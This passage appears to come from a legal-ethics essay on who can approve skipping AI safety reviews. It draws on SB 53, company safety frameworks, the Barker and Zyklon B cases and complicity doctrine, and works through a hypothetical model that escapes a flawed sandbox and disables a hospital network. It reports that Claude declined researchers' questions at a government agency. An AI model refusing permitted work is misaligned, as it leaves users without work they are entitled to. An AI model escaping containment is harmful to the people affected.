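It matters which document the law enforces, because OpenAI has two. Its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* predates the Act, but in May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and named that as its framework under SB 53. The procedures in the newer document apply to models that OpenAI has released and, only "in some cases", to models in internal use, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. A training run that ends before anyone deploys the model may not be covered.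 The newer document refers to an appendix of the older one for details of who decides on deployment, but it is arguable whether that makes the appendix legally binding.

Anthropic also separates its legal compliance documents from its main safety policy, which it says it wants to keep focused on the most serious risks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by TheZvi, relays the critic Nathan Calvin's charge that the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. SB 53 requires frameworks to address catastrophic risk from internal use, so if Calvin is right, the framework may be inadequate. But an employee could hardly breach a provision that the framework doesn't contain. The separation gives each company a detailed policy that it can treat as voluntary and a shorter one that the state can enforce, and a breach of the detailed policy may have no consequences under SB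 53.

### Who can approve what

The three developers give the final decision to different people.

| Developer | Who decides | Who else has a say | Main record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends; the board may reverse the decision | Reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards; the group's decision and reasoning |
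| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the safety policy | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hear of the decision and sometimes have to approve it | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Google DeepMind | "The appropriate corporate governance body", in the wording of February 2025 | Outside parties, where required or appropriate | A safety case, which is a written argument that the risk is acceptable |

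OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from April 2025 and which the company still relied on in 2026, allows leadership to decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster" a decision by delaying its advice. Leadership also appoints the group's members. The power to decide without the group does not obviously let leadership drop the tests, since every covered model must go through evaluations before deployment and the results must go to the group. A committee of the board can also delay a major release until it is satisfied about safety (OpenAI, 2025).

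OpenAI's rules for training are less definite than its rules for release. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only for models that reach the "Critical" level of capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says Astra became the first such model in September 2026. A model must pass a safety review between stages, but OpenAI says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" look at the outcome. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff must write down why they consider a model's risk acceptable and what could make that judgement out of date. A manager who says that someone approved a covered deployment should therefore be able to point to a document.

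Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, assigns approval of relevant development and deployment decisions to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Much of the checking on internal use happens later. If Anthropic starts using a significantly riskier model internally between two Risk Reports, it must explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. It also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. These records would reveal a bad decision, but possibly after the model had been running for weeks.

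Google DeepMind required safety case reviews before external launches when a model reached certain dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind (2025) extended this requirement to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the stricter security standard but calls the new governance section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. If employees do not know which body must approve a model, they can't easily tell whether a claimed approval is real.

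OpenAI and Anthropic also treat exceptions differently. OpenAI may relax a safeguard if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change will not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the board, must both approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already creating the danger. Anthropic must also report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described. Neither set of rules allows a vice-president to waive a review privately.

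### Approval after the event

A company can sometimes approve an employee's act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. This works well for contracts but badly for safety reviews, because a review is meant to find problems before anyone runs the model.

In 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. The New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (Roose, 2024) reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After publication, a Microsoft spokesman said that Bing had run small tests with an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand but had approved them later.

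OpenAI's directors apparently learned of the missing approval by accident. Hagey (2025), in *The Optimist*, a biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, writes that an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. The later approval suggests that the tests might have been approved if someone had asked in time, which is relevant to how much harm the omission risked, but it does not show that whoever launched them had permission.

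### "Legal has cleared it"

Managers often rely on a lawyer's approval as well as an executive's. In American law, a defendant who followed a lawyer's advice can use that as evidence of good faith, if three things are true:

- **Full disclosure.** The defendant told the lawyer all the important facts before acting. Someone who asks whether the company may start a training run, and leaves out that the safety review has not happened, has no advice about the run that actually took place.
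- **Good faith.** The defendant sincerely wanted to know whether the plan was legal. Asking one lawyer after another until somebody agrees suggests otherwise.
- **Actual reliance.** The defendant received advice that the plan was legal and acted because of it. A memo that arrives after the run has started does not count, and neither does advice whose conditions the defendant ignored.

Even then, a lawyer's advice helps mainly with offences that require the defendant to have known they were breaking the law or to have meant to deceive. If the offence only requires knowledge of the facts, the lawyer's mistake about the law is usually no defence. The advice may still reduce moral blame, since a careful person would ask an expert.

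The defence of having followed legal advice becomes weaker each time the advice is passed on. Suppose a lawyer tells the vice-president that a small update to an existing model needs no new review, provided that its capabilities have not changed much. The vice-president tells the manager that legal is fine with skipping the review, and the manager tells the engineer that legal has cleared it. By then the message has lost both the lawyer's condition and the restriction to small updates. The engineer disclosed nothing to the lawyer and does not know what the lawyer was asked. The engineer may have made an honest mistake, but cannot claim to have followed legal advice. Legal clearance also does not show that the model is safe, because a lawyer can judge whether a rule requires a test but usually cannot judge whether the model will escape.

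A disputed episode at OpenAI shows how a claim of approval can be wrong even when it has been relayed only once. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go through the joint safety board. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who denied saying so. Hagey found the exchange among documents that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, compiled for the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. In October 2025 Sutskever testified, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, that most of the screenshots in his memo had come from Murati.

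OpenAI reinstated Altman within days. In March 2024 it announced that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety. That finding does not settle who said what about GPT-4 Turbo. Two people can also remember a lawyer's ambiguous remark differently, so the conflicting accounts alone do not prove that anyone lied. Murati still set a good example for anyone who hears that legal has approved something, because she asked the lawyer.

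A manager who did receive proper legal advice may find it hard to prove. The company controls whether its legal advice stays confidential, and it can refuse to let an employee disclose that advice even when the employee needs it as a defence. In 2015 a federal judge in New York held that Kurt Lofrano, a Wells Fargo executive whom the government was suing for fraud, could not use the bank's legal advice in his defence because the bank would not give up its privilege.

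### The manager's defence

Whether the vice-president's permission helps the manager depends first on the company's rules. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the chief executive would need to have designated the vice-president to decide. Under one like Anthropic's, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide. The manager may honestly have thought that a vice-president was senior enough, which is more reasonable if the company has never said who can waive a review than if it has published the answer.

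If the vice-president did have the power, and the framework is purely voluntary, the manager broke no company rule by starting the run. But the manager may still have wronged other people, such as the hospital whose network the model could disable. The hospital never agreed to the risk, and the vice-president could not agree on its behalf. If the manager knew the sandbox had holes, they had a reason to object no matter who in the company approved the run.

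If the missing review was part of the company's framework under SB 53, the waiver has no legal effect, because an executive cannot excuse the company from a statutory duty. The company would be in violation, since the Act places the duty to comply on the developer, but the manager would still have helped cause the violation.

The false project name is harder to defend. Permission to skip a review does not include permission to mislead the reviewers, who need accurate records to find out whether anyone has waived a review improperly. If the name was the manager's own idea, nobody authorised it. If the vice-president suggested it, the manager had the same reason as the engineer to doubt that the waiver was proper. The manager could have asked the vice-president to confirm the waiver in writing and copy in the reviewers. A refusal would have been a strong sign that the vice-president had no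 power to grant the waiver.

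## Government authorisation and classified AI programmes

Suppose the customer in the worked case is a government agency, and the manager tells the engineer that the agency has approved the run at the highest level. If this is true, the approval can permit more than a vice-president's waiver could, because a state makes the law and can allow its agents to do what would otherwise be a crime. For example, a police officer with a valid warrant may search a house against the owner's wishes, and a soldier may kill enemy soldiers in battle.

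The permission still has to come from an official with the legal power to give it. Apparent authority can bind a company to a contract, but it does not usually bind the US government. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), a government agent told Idaho farmers that their wheat was insurable, although the regulations excluded it. The Supreme Court held that the farmers could not collect on the policy, because anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded their authority.

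### Permission and mistaken advice

A defendant who pleads public authority claims that the government authorised the act. A typical example is an informant who buys drugs on police instructions. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the defence require real authority, so the defence fails if the official who gave permission had no power to give it.

A separate defence covers people whom an official has misinformed about the law. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned a protest leader's conviction for demonstrating near a courthouse because the police chief had told him where he could stand. The Model Penal Code allows this defence to someone who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later proved wrong. The statement can be a statute, a judgment, an administrative permission, or an interpretation by the official responsible for that area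 of law. The act remains unlawful under this defence, but it seems unfair for the state to punish someone for believing its own statement of the law.

### The Fielding break-in

The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Barker* (1976) is the best-known case about people who relied on an approval they could not check. In 1971 a White House unit wanted the psychiatric records of Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Ellsberg's psychiatrist, Lewis Fielding, had refused to speak to the FBI. The unit proposed a covert operation to examine Fielding's files, and John Ehrlichman, the president's assistant for domestic affairs, approved it in writing, "Provided that it is not traceable back to the White House."

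The unit's leaders did not want White House employees to enter the office. Howard Hunt, a former CIA officer who worked for the unit, therefore recruited Bernard Barker, who had served under him in the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Barker recruited Eugenio Martinez, whom the CIA still paid a retainer. Hunt told them his organisation ranked above the FBI and the CIA, and that the operation concerned a traitor who was passing secrets to the Soviet embassy. He gave them no written orders, but their CIA superiors had never given them any either. The men forced the door, opened the filing cabinets with a crowbar and scattered pills to make the break-in look like an addict's burglary. They did not find the file. Hunt covered their expenses and paid $100 for lost income.

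The trial judge told the jury that a mistake about the legality of the search was no excuse. The jury convicted both men of conspiring to violate Fielding's civil rights, and the judge sentenced them to probation. The appeals court reversed the convictions by two votes to one and ordered a new trial, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons.

Judge Malcolm Wilkey would have allowed the defence if the men could show facts that made it reasonable to rely on Hunt, and a plausible legal theory under which Hunt could have had the authority he claimed. He thought they could show both. They knew Hunt as a CIA man, he worked at the White House, and their training had taught them not to ask for details. The legal theory was plausible because the Justice Department had long maintained that a president could authorise warrantless searches in foreign espionage cases. Wilkey did not think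 the theory had to be correct, since two laymen could hardly be expected to know that the attorney general was wrong.

Judge Robert Merhige preferred a narrower rule, close to the Model Penal Code's. Under it, the defendant must have reasonably relied on a statement of law from an official whose job included interpreting, administering or enforcing the law in that field. Relying on someone who merely seems to be an official is not enough. Merhige thought a jury could find that Ehrlichman had at least implied the break-in was legal, and that Hunt had passed this on.

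Judge Harold Leventhal, dissenting, pointed out that the men had never claimed to believe that the president or the attorney general had approved the break-in, and that Martinez had admitted it might be illegal for a "normal citizen". When Martinez asked his CIA case officer about Hunt, the officer replied that Hunt no longer worked for the agency, but Martinez assumed that this was a cover story. Leventhal noted that Martinez would have kept his belief whichever answer he got.

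The same three judges upheld Ehrlichman's conviction in *United States of America v. John D. Ehrlichman* (1977). He argued that the president could delegate the power to order such a search. The court said it did not need to decide whether the president or the attorney general could have authorised this one, because nobody claimed that either had. Ehrlichman's belief that the search was legal was no defence, since the offence required only an intention to do something that in fact violated a firmly established right.

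Two men at the bottom of the chain won a chance to argue that they had been misled, but Ehrlichman, who approved the operation, did not. This seems morally right, since Ehrlichman, unlike Barker, could have asked the president. *Barker* is a weak precedent, though, because no two judges agreed on a rule.

### What a president can authorise

Claims of secret presidential approval are easier to assess now, because a statute, 50 U.S.C. 3093, sets out how a president must approve a covert action. It defines this as an activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while concealing the American government's role. The procedure has five main parts:

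1. The president must determine that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security, according to govinfo's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the official text.
2. The president must put this determination in a written "finding". In an emergency the president can decide first, but must make a record immediately and produce the finding within 48 hours.
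3. The finding must name each agency that will fund the action or play a significant part in it. Contractors who take part must follow either the CIA's rules or written rules that their own agency has adopted.
4. The president must report the finding to the congressional intelligence committees as soon as possible after approval and before the action starts, as the Congressional Research Service (2019) explains. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit the notice to eight congressional leaders.
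5. The finding cannot approve something that has already happened, and it cannot authorise a violation of the Constitution or a federal statute.

According to PolicyRisk's summary of a neighbouring section, intelligence activities can begin without the committees' approval, but the president must promptly tell the committees about any illegal activity. A covert action can therefore be secret from the public without being covert in the sense of the worked case, because the people entitled to know have been told.

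The fifth rule matters most to someone who fears prosecution, because even a genuine finding is no defence to a charge of breaking a federal statute. A finding may still authorise a breach of another country's law, since the rule does not mention foreign law.

Using an AI model to sabotage a foreign government's network might be a covert action, but training the model is not one in itself. If the manager in the worked case said that a presidential finding covered the missing safety review, the engineer should be suspicious, because findings approve operations abroad, not a company's training run at home.

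### Legal opinions as a shield

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch on what the law allows. In August 2002 it advised the CIA that waterboarding and other harsh interrogation methods would not violate the federal law against torture. The department withdrew its broadest opinion on the subject in 2004.

Congress then gave interrogators a statutory defence in section 1004 of the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005. It covers American officials, service members and other agents who interrogated foreigners suspected of terrorism. The government must have authorised the interrogation practices and determined that they were lawful at the time. The defendant must not have known that the practices were unlawful, and a person of ordinary sense and understanding would not have known either. This is close to the military test for superior orders, but under section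 1004 good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice should also be an important factor. The section does not provide immunity from prosecution.

In practice, the opinions protected people before any court had to apply the test. In April 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder announced that the Justice Department would not prosecute interrogators who had acted in good faith and within its legal guidance. The department's ethics office found that the two lawyers mainly responsible for the 2002 opinions had committed professional misconduct, but a senior official overruled it and found only poor judgement.

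There is a good case for protecting people who rely on official advice. Merhige thought it unreasonable to expect a citizen to understand the law better than the official whose job is to interpret it. Wilkey added that the state wants people to help when officials ask. He compared the burglars with Richard Helms, a former CIA director who had personally authorised a different break-in in 1971. The attorney general declined to prosecute Helms, who had believed that a statute permitted the break-in. If a director can escape prosecution for an honest mistake about the law, it is hard to justify punishing people who carry out orders like his.

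The objection to this defence is that leaders can use it to create immunity. Leventhal warned that officials could pass their "dirty work" to private citizens, whom the defence would protect. Merhige replied that an official who knowingly misstates the law is guilty himself. This answers the objection only if someone prosecutes the official, as happened to Ehrlichman. After the interrogations, the staff and the leaders could both say they had relied on the lawyers, and the lawyers had only given advice, so no one was punished for deciding to use the methods the lawyers had approved.

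This objection seems strong against protecting anyone who holds an official opinion, but weaker against Merhige's narrow rule. It would be weaker still if the protection applied only when the adviser knew the real facts and was free to say no. A subordinate can learn little about the law from an opinion that leaders commissioned to get a particular answer, but may have no way of knowing how the opinion came about.

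### Secret military AI programmes

The Defense Department runs some of its most sensitive work as special access programmes, which restrict access more tightly than their classification level would require. By law (10 U.S.C. 119), the department must notify the congressional defence committees and wait 30 days before starting one. For especially sensitive programmes, the secretary can limit much of the reporting to each committee's chair and senior minority member. An engineer may therefore be told, truthfully, that a programme has approval that almost nobody can see. But Congress can know that a programme exists without knowing that someone skipped a safety review.

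Weapons have their own approval process. The January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them, though the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons, and the department can change it without asking Congress. It also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so if the model in the worked case is good at breaking into computers, a claim that it has passed the directive's review would be odd.

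### When a contractor can use the government's permission

Contractors sued for harm they caused while working for the government have two main defences. Both come from Supreme Court cases, and the Court interpreted both narrowly in 2026.

In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a contractor building dikes on the Missouri River for the government had washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The US Supreme Court held that the contractor was not liable, because the government had validly authorised the work and the contractor had stayed within its instructions. In February 2026, in *GEO Group v. Menocal*, a case about a private immigration detention centre, the court held that *Yearsley* gives contractors a defence but not an immunity. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the protection ends if the authorisation was illegal or the contractor exceeded it. A contractor that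 loses this argument before trial must usually wait until after the trial to appeal.

*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a military helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards, as the government's design required. A pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer. The court said that a military supplier is protected from liability if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers it knew about.

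The latest ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, decided in April 2026. A Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor at an American base in Afghanistan built a bomb there with tools he did not need for his job. He killed five people and badly injured Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the man as its contract required. The court ruled six to three that Hencely could sue Fluor under state law, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the lax supervision. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that state courts should not judge security arrangements in an active war zone.

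The majority used an example from *Boyle* in which the government orders an air conditioner with a certain cooling capacity but does not say how to build it. The manufacturer can then satisfy both the contract and a state law that requires a safety feature. Similarly, an agency might order a model with certain hacking abilities without specifying the sandbox in which the company trains it. If the model then escapes and disables a hospital's network, the company cannot easily claim that the government directed the careless training. It would have a better defence if the agency had specified the sandbox, knew about its security flaws and told the company to go ahead.

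These cases concern compensation rather than crime, but they limit how far a defendant can rely on government approval. The majority also recalled the case of Captain Little, who seized a Danish ship on the navy secretary's orders. The court held him personally liable in 1804, despite his "pure intention", because the orders went beyond the statute. Congress can decide otherwise, as it did when it protected contractors in the atomic weapons testing programme from certain suits, and it could presumably protect AI contractors in the same way.

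### Anthropic and "all lawful" uses

A company can also try to keep some control by writing limits into the contract. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The negotiations failed, and on 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The designation barred its products from Pentagon contracts.

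The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a model that might refuse to work. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon's evidence was that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. A refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, since voters cannot remove a supplier as they can a government.

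Anthropic replied that the law was meant for suppliers with hostile intentions, and that Hegseth was punishing the company for speaking publicly about AI safety. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment.

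On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one of the two designations, holding that it went beyond the statute and was unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the D.C. case covers "any person". The D.C. Circuit also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. It treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the required advance procedure as harmless.

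On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court had still not decided whether to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would. The designation upheld in the ruling remains in force.

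A company that accepts "all lawful purposes" lets the government's lawyers decide what is lawful, often in secret. Those lawyers can be badly wrong, as they were in the interrogation opinions. The phrase also permits dangerous uses that no law forbids. Anthropic's approach has a weakness too, because a supplier may be unable to see whether a customer respects its limits in classified work. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, other contractors may hesitate to ask for limits.

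### What the engineer may assume

In the classified variant, the engineer can reasonably assume secrecy is normal. Many things that would be warning signs in an ordinary company mean little here. Missing paperwork may be in a system the engineer cannot open, and colleagues may not be allowed to discuss the project. Even the false project name could be a legitimate cover name, as long as cleared reviewers know which run it refers to.

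The engineer cannot assume that a secret programme is exempt from safety rules. An agency may be able to drop a review that only its own contract requires. But California's SB 53 stops applying only where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, so if the contract does not mention safety reviews, the company probably still has to follow its published framework.

The manager's word would also be a weak basis for a defence. Barker relied on a man who worked at the White House, and Merhige required a statement of law from a responsible official. The engineer has only heard from a private employee that an unnamed person in the government approved something. Under Wilkey's broader test, the engineer could point to years of classified work in which such messages proved true, but would still need a plausible reason to think the agency could waive this review.

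The engineer may not be able to read the approval but can ask who gave it. The company's security officer can confirm that the classified contract exists. A cleared official at the agency, such as the contracting officer, could confirm that the agency knows the review is missing and say whether the agency has the power to proceed without it. Neither answer needs to reveal what the model is for. If the official says there is no such approval, the engineer should not assume, as Martinez did, that the denial is part of the cover.

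If a responsible official confirms that the programme is authorised and the engineer has no reason to doubt it, the engineer has done about as much as anyone in that position can do to check. If the confirmation was false, the official bears most of the blame for the missing review. But an engineer who knows that the sandbox has holes should still report them, because the official may have approved the run without knowing about them.

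## Staff and managers who know only part of the plan

The engineer in the worked case may not know that the review is missing, and the policy officer may believe that it took place. Under the criminal law of complicity, a person who helps with someone else's crime can also be guilty of it, depending largely on what they knew and when they learned it.

### What counts as help

US federal law punishes anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a crime as if they had committed it themselves. In *Rosemond v. United States*, Kagan (2014) explained for the Supreme Court what prosecutors have to prove. Justus Rosemond and another man went to a park to sell a pound of marijuana. A buyer punched one of them and ran off with the drugs, and one of the sellers fired a gun, though witnesses disagreed about which. Prosecutors argued that Rosemond was guilty of using a gun in a drug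 deal even if the other man had fired it.

A helper is guilty if they do something to further the crime and intend to help bring it about. Almost any contribution is enough, and helping with one part counts as helping with the whole. The Court had earlier upheld the convictions of people who hid a tax evader's assets, although they had nothing to do with his false return. Two people therefore cannot escape guilt by dividing the work between them. If starting a run without a review were a crime, a technician who only reserved the computers for it would be an accomplice if they had the necessary intent.

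The intent must cover the whole crime, so Rosemond had to intend an armed drug deal, not just a drug deal, though he did not have to want the gun there. Kagan held that someone who actively takes part with full knowledge of the plan intends it, whether they join "with a happy heart or a sense of foreboding". An engineer who carries out a plan despite disliking it therefore has no better defence than one who supports it.

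The helper must also learn of the plan early enough to object or walk away. A man who first sees a gun halfway through a drug deal may be safest finishing the deal. The trial judge had not explained this to the jury, so the Supreme Court sent the case back. An engineer who learns on the third day of a training run that nobody reviewed it did not start it with guilty knowledge. But stopping a training run is much safer than leaving an armed drug deal, so an engineer who lets the run continue is making a new choice.

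In a footnote, the Court left open whether someone who only incidentally facilitates a crime is liable, such as a gun shop owner who sells a gun to a criminal, knowing but not caring how he will use it. A company that rents computers to the developer could be in a similar position if it knew about the missing review. The Model Penal Code generally requires an accomplice to have the purpose of promoting the offence, so an indifferent supplier might not be guilty under it.

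### Knowing, suspecting and relaying

An engineer cannot plead ignorance if they know that the review is missing and that the false name will mislead the reviewers. If they are honestly mistaken about both, they may be innocent, but the manager who deceived them is still guilty, because federal law also punishes anyone who wilfully causes another person to perform a criminal act.

An engineer who only suspects that something is wrong is harder to judge. For example, the project folder may contain no review, and the manager may change the subject when asked about it. A court may treat the engineer's suspicion as knowledge if the engineer deliberately avoided confirming it. Morally, suspicion alone obliges the engineer to ask again.

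A manager who passes on an instruction knowing what it means is also helping, because words and encouragement count as help. Being only a messenger does not remove that responsibility. An assistant who forwards the same message without understanding it has done nothing wrong.

Intermediaries also tend to change the instructions they pass on. In *Seeking a Variable Standard of Individual Moral Responsibility in Organizations*, Skerker (2013) imagines a general who orders his army to take a valley. A colonel decides this requires seizing a town, and a sergeant in the town sends his squad into a booby-trapped building. Skerker thinks each should answer for his own interpretation of the order and for what he added to it. By this standard, if the false project name was the manager's idea, the manager answers for it, even though the vice-president cancelled the review.

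### The Zyklon B trial

*The Zyklon B Case*, the official report of a British military trial in Hamburg in March 1946, shows how much can depend on an employee's position. Bruno Tesch owned a pest control firm that sold Zyklon B, a poison gas for killing lice and other vermin. The SS bought it for concentration camps and used it to murder prisoners. Prosecutors charged Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and his senior technician Joachim Drosihn with supplying the gas knowing that it was used to kill people. All three denied knowing this.

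A former bookkeeper testified that in 1942 he had seen a travel report by Tesch in the firm's files. He said it described a meeting about killing Jews with prussic acid, at which Tesch proposed using the same method as for vermin and promised to train SS men. A stenographer said Tesch had told her that people were being gassed and had seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied all of this.

Weinbacher said that he had never read such a report. But in *Statement at the trial of Bruno Tesch*, Tesch swore that all incoming orders went through Weinbacher, and that Weinbacher ran the firm while Tesch was away, about 200 days a year. The sales figures attached to the statement show about 7.5 tonnes of gas going to Auschwitz in 1942 and 12.2 tonnes in 1943. Tesch's lawyer argued that the SS could have needed that much for delousing, but the court convicted both men and sentenced them to death.

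Drosihn had probably seen more of the camps than Weinbacher, who said he had never been inside one. Drosihn had checked delousing chambers at Sachsenhausen and Ravensbrück, and claimed he once told Tesch he had seen things there contrary to human dignity. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, said that knowledge alone could not make Drosihn guilty if he was unable to influence or prevent the supply of gas. The court acquitted him. According to exhibition material on the trial from Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme (2017), nobody could prove he had any influence over the sales, and he later returned to the firm as a partner.

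Drosihn's lack of influence was a good defence against the charge of supplying the gas, but it would not morally excuse him for staying at the firm if he knew what its customer was doing. The engineer in the worked case has more influence than Drosihn had, because the engineer personally starts the run. A colleague who only maintains the computers is closer to Drosihn's position.

### When nobody knows enough

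The Hamburg prosecutors could accuse two men who had both knowledge and control, but a large organisation may have no such person. In *Moral Responsibility in the Age of Bureaucracy*, a 1992 *Michigan Law Review* article, David Luban, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman argue that bureaucracies can divide knowledge so finely that nobody has a guilty mind. If blame requires knowledge, people who do the work without knowing its purpose have an excuse, and so do those who set the purpose without knowing how others are achieving it.

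In *Culpable Ignorance in a Collective Setting*, Hormio describes a spy ring in which one spy knows the target, another the method, and a third the time and place. Together they can carry out the mission, but none of them knows beforehand what it is. In the worked case, a security tester might know that the sandbox has holes, a researcher that the model is good at breaking into computers, and a scheduler that there was no review. Each fact alone might not alarm the person who knew it, but someone who knew all three would have a strong reason to stop the run.

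Courts can deal with knowledge split among employees more easily when the defendant is the company. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals. It allowed the jury to treat the combined knowledge of the bank's employees as the bank's own. Other courts have been wary of using this method to prove an intention to deceive, because combining what several innocent people knew does not show that anyone meant to mislead. The method also does not make any individual employee guilty.

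### The duty to ask

Luban, Strudler and Wasserman argue that because employees know their organisation divides information, they should try to learn what their work contributes to and should report problems to their superiors. In their view, an employee who fails to do this is to blame for that failure, even if they did not foresee the harm that followed.

Hormio uses the philosopher Holly Smith's analysis of culpable ignorance, in which a person acts in ignorance because of an earlier failure. The engineer might fail to investigate, for example by never opening the page that lists approvals. The manager might prevent later discovery by telling the team to keep safety questions out of the project's records. Or the engineer might hear on Monday that all the reviewers are away for the week, hear on Tuesday that they have approved the run, and fail to draw the obvious inference.

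Sometimes someone else is to blame for an employee's ignorance. In another of Hormio's examples, a manager at an electronics company asks whether a new batch of toasters is safe. Senior management knows of a fault but denies it, so she lets her team sell them. Hormio blames senior management or the company, not the manager who asked. An employee who asks a sensible question and receives a convincing lie has probably done enough.

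No employee can check everything, and in secret work asking too much can itself break the rules. The duty to ask should therefore be stronger when the possible harm is serious, when there are warning signs, and when asking is easy or part of the person's job. The engineer, who can find out whether a review took place by sending the reviewers one message, has a stronger duty to ask than an accountant who pays the electricity bill and has no particular reason to ask.

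In *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998), the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens compares much the same options as Thompson: blaming the organisation, its leaders, everyone equally or each person separately. He also asks where an employee's loyalty should lie: with superiors, conscience, colleagues, a profession or fellow citizens. An engineer who owes loyalty only to superiors can leave the question of the review to the manager, but one who owes it to a profession or the public has to ask. Bovens accepts that this is fair to expect only if employees are free to act on what they learn, so a company that punishes people for asking questions shares the blame for their silence.

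### Google's Dragonfly project

Managers can also restrict what reviewers learn. Google began developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, in 2017. The Intercept revealed the project in August 2018 and reported that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had known about it. About 1,400 employees then signed a letter complaining that they lacked "the information required to make ethically-informed decisions about our work".

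In November The Intercept published claims by Yonatan Zunger, a former Google engineer who had worked on the project's privacy review. Zunger said that the head of Google's China operations did not think privacy, security and legal staff should be able to question his product decisions. According to the report, managers also shut privacy and security reviewers out of important meetings. Google answered that it had consulted many privacy and security engineers. It said the project was exploratory and had never reached the full privacy review that any launch would require. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project.

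Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can consult reviewers without telling them everything. Google was entitled to keep an unreleased product secret from most of its staff. Dragonfly was covert in the sense of the worked case only if it was hidden from people entitled to see it, such as the reviewers. Google's answer about a final review before launch does not establish what they were entitled to see earlier. Keeping reviewers uninformed is more serious than doing the same to ordinary engineers, because often only reviewers have the job of putting the separate facts together.

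### Volkswagen

Quartz's *When a company does something wrong* applies the idea of divided knowledge to Volkswagen. It relies on a philosophical argument that a group can sometimes foresee a harm that no member could foresee alone. That argument may fit some people at Volkswagen, but not the engineers who designed the company's cheating software.

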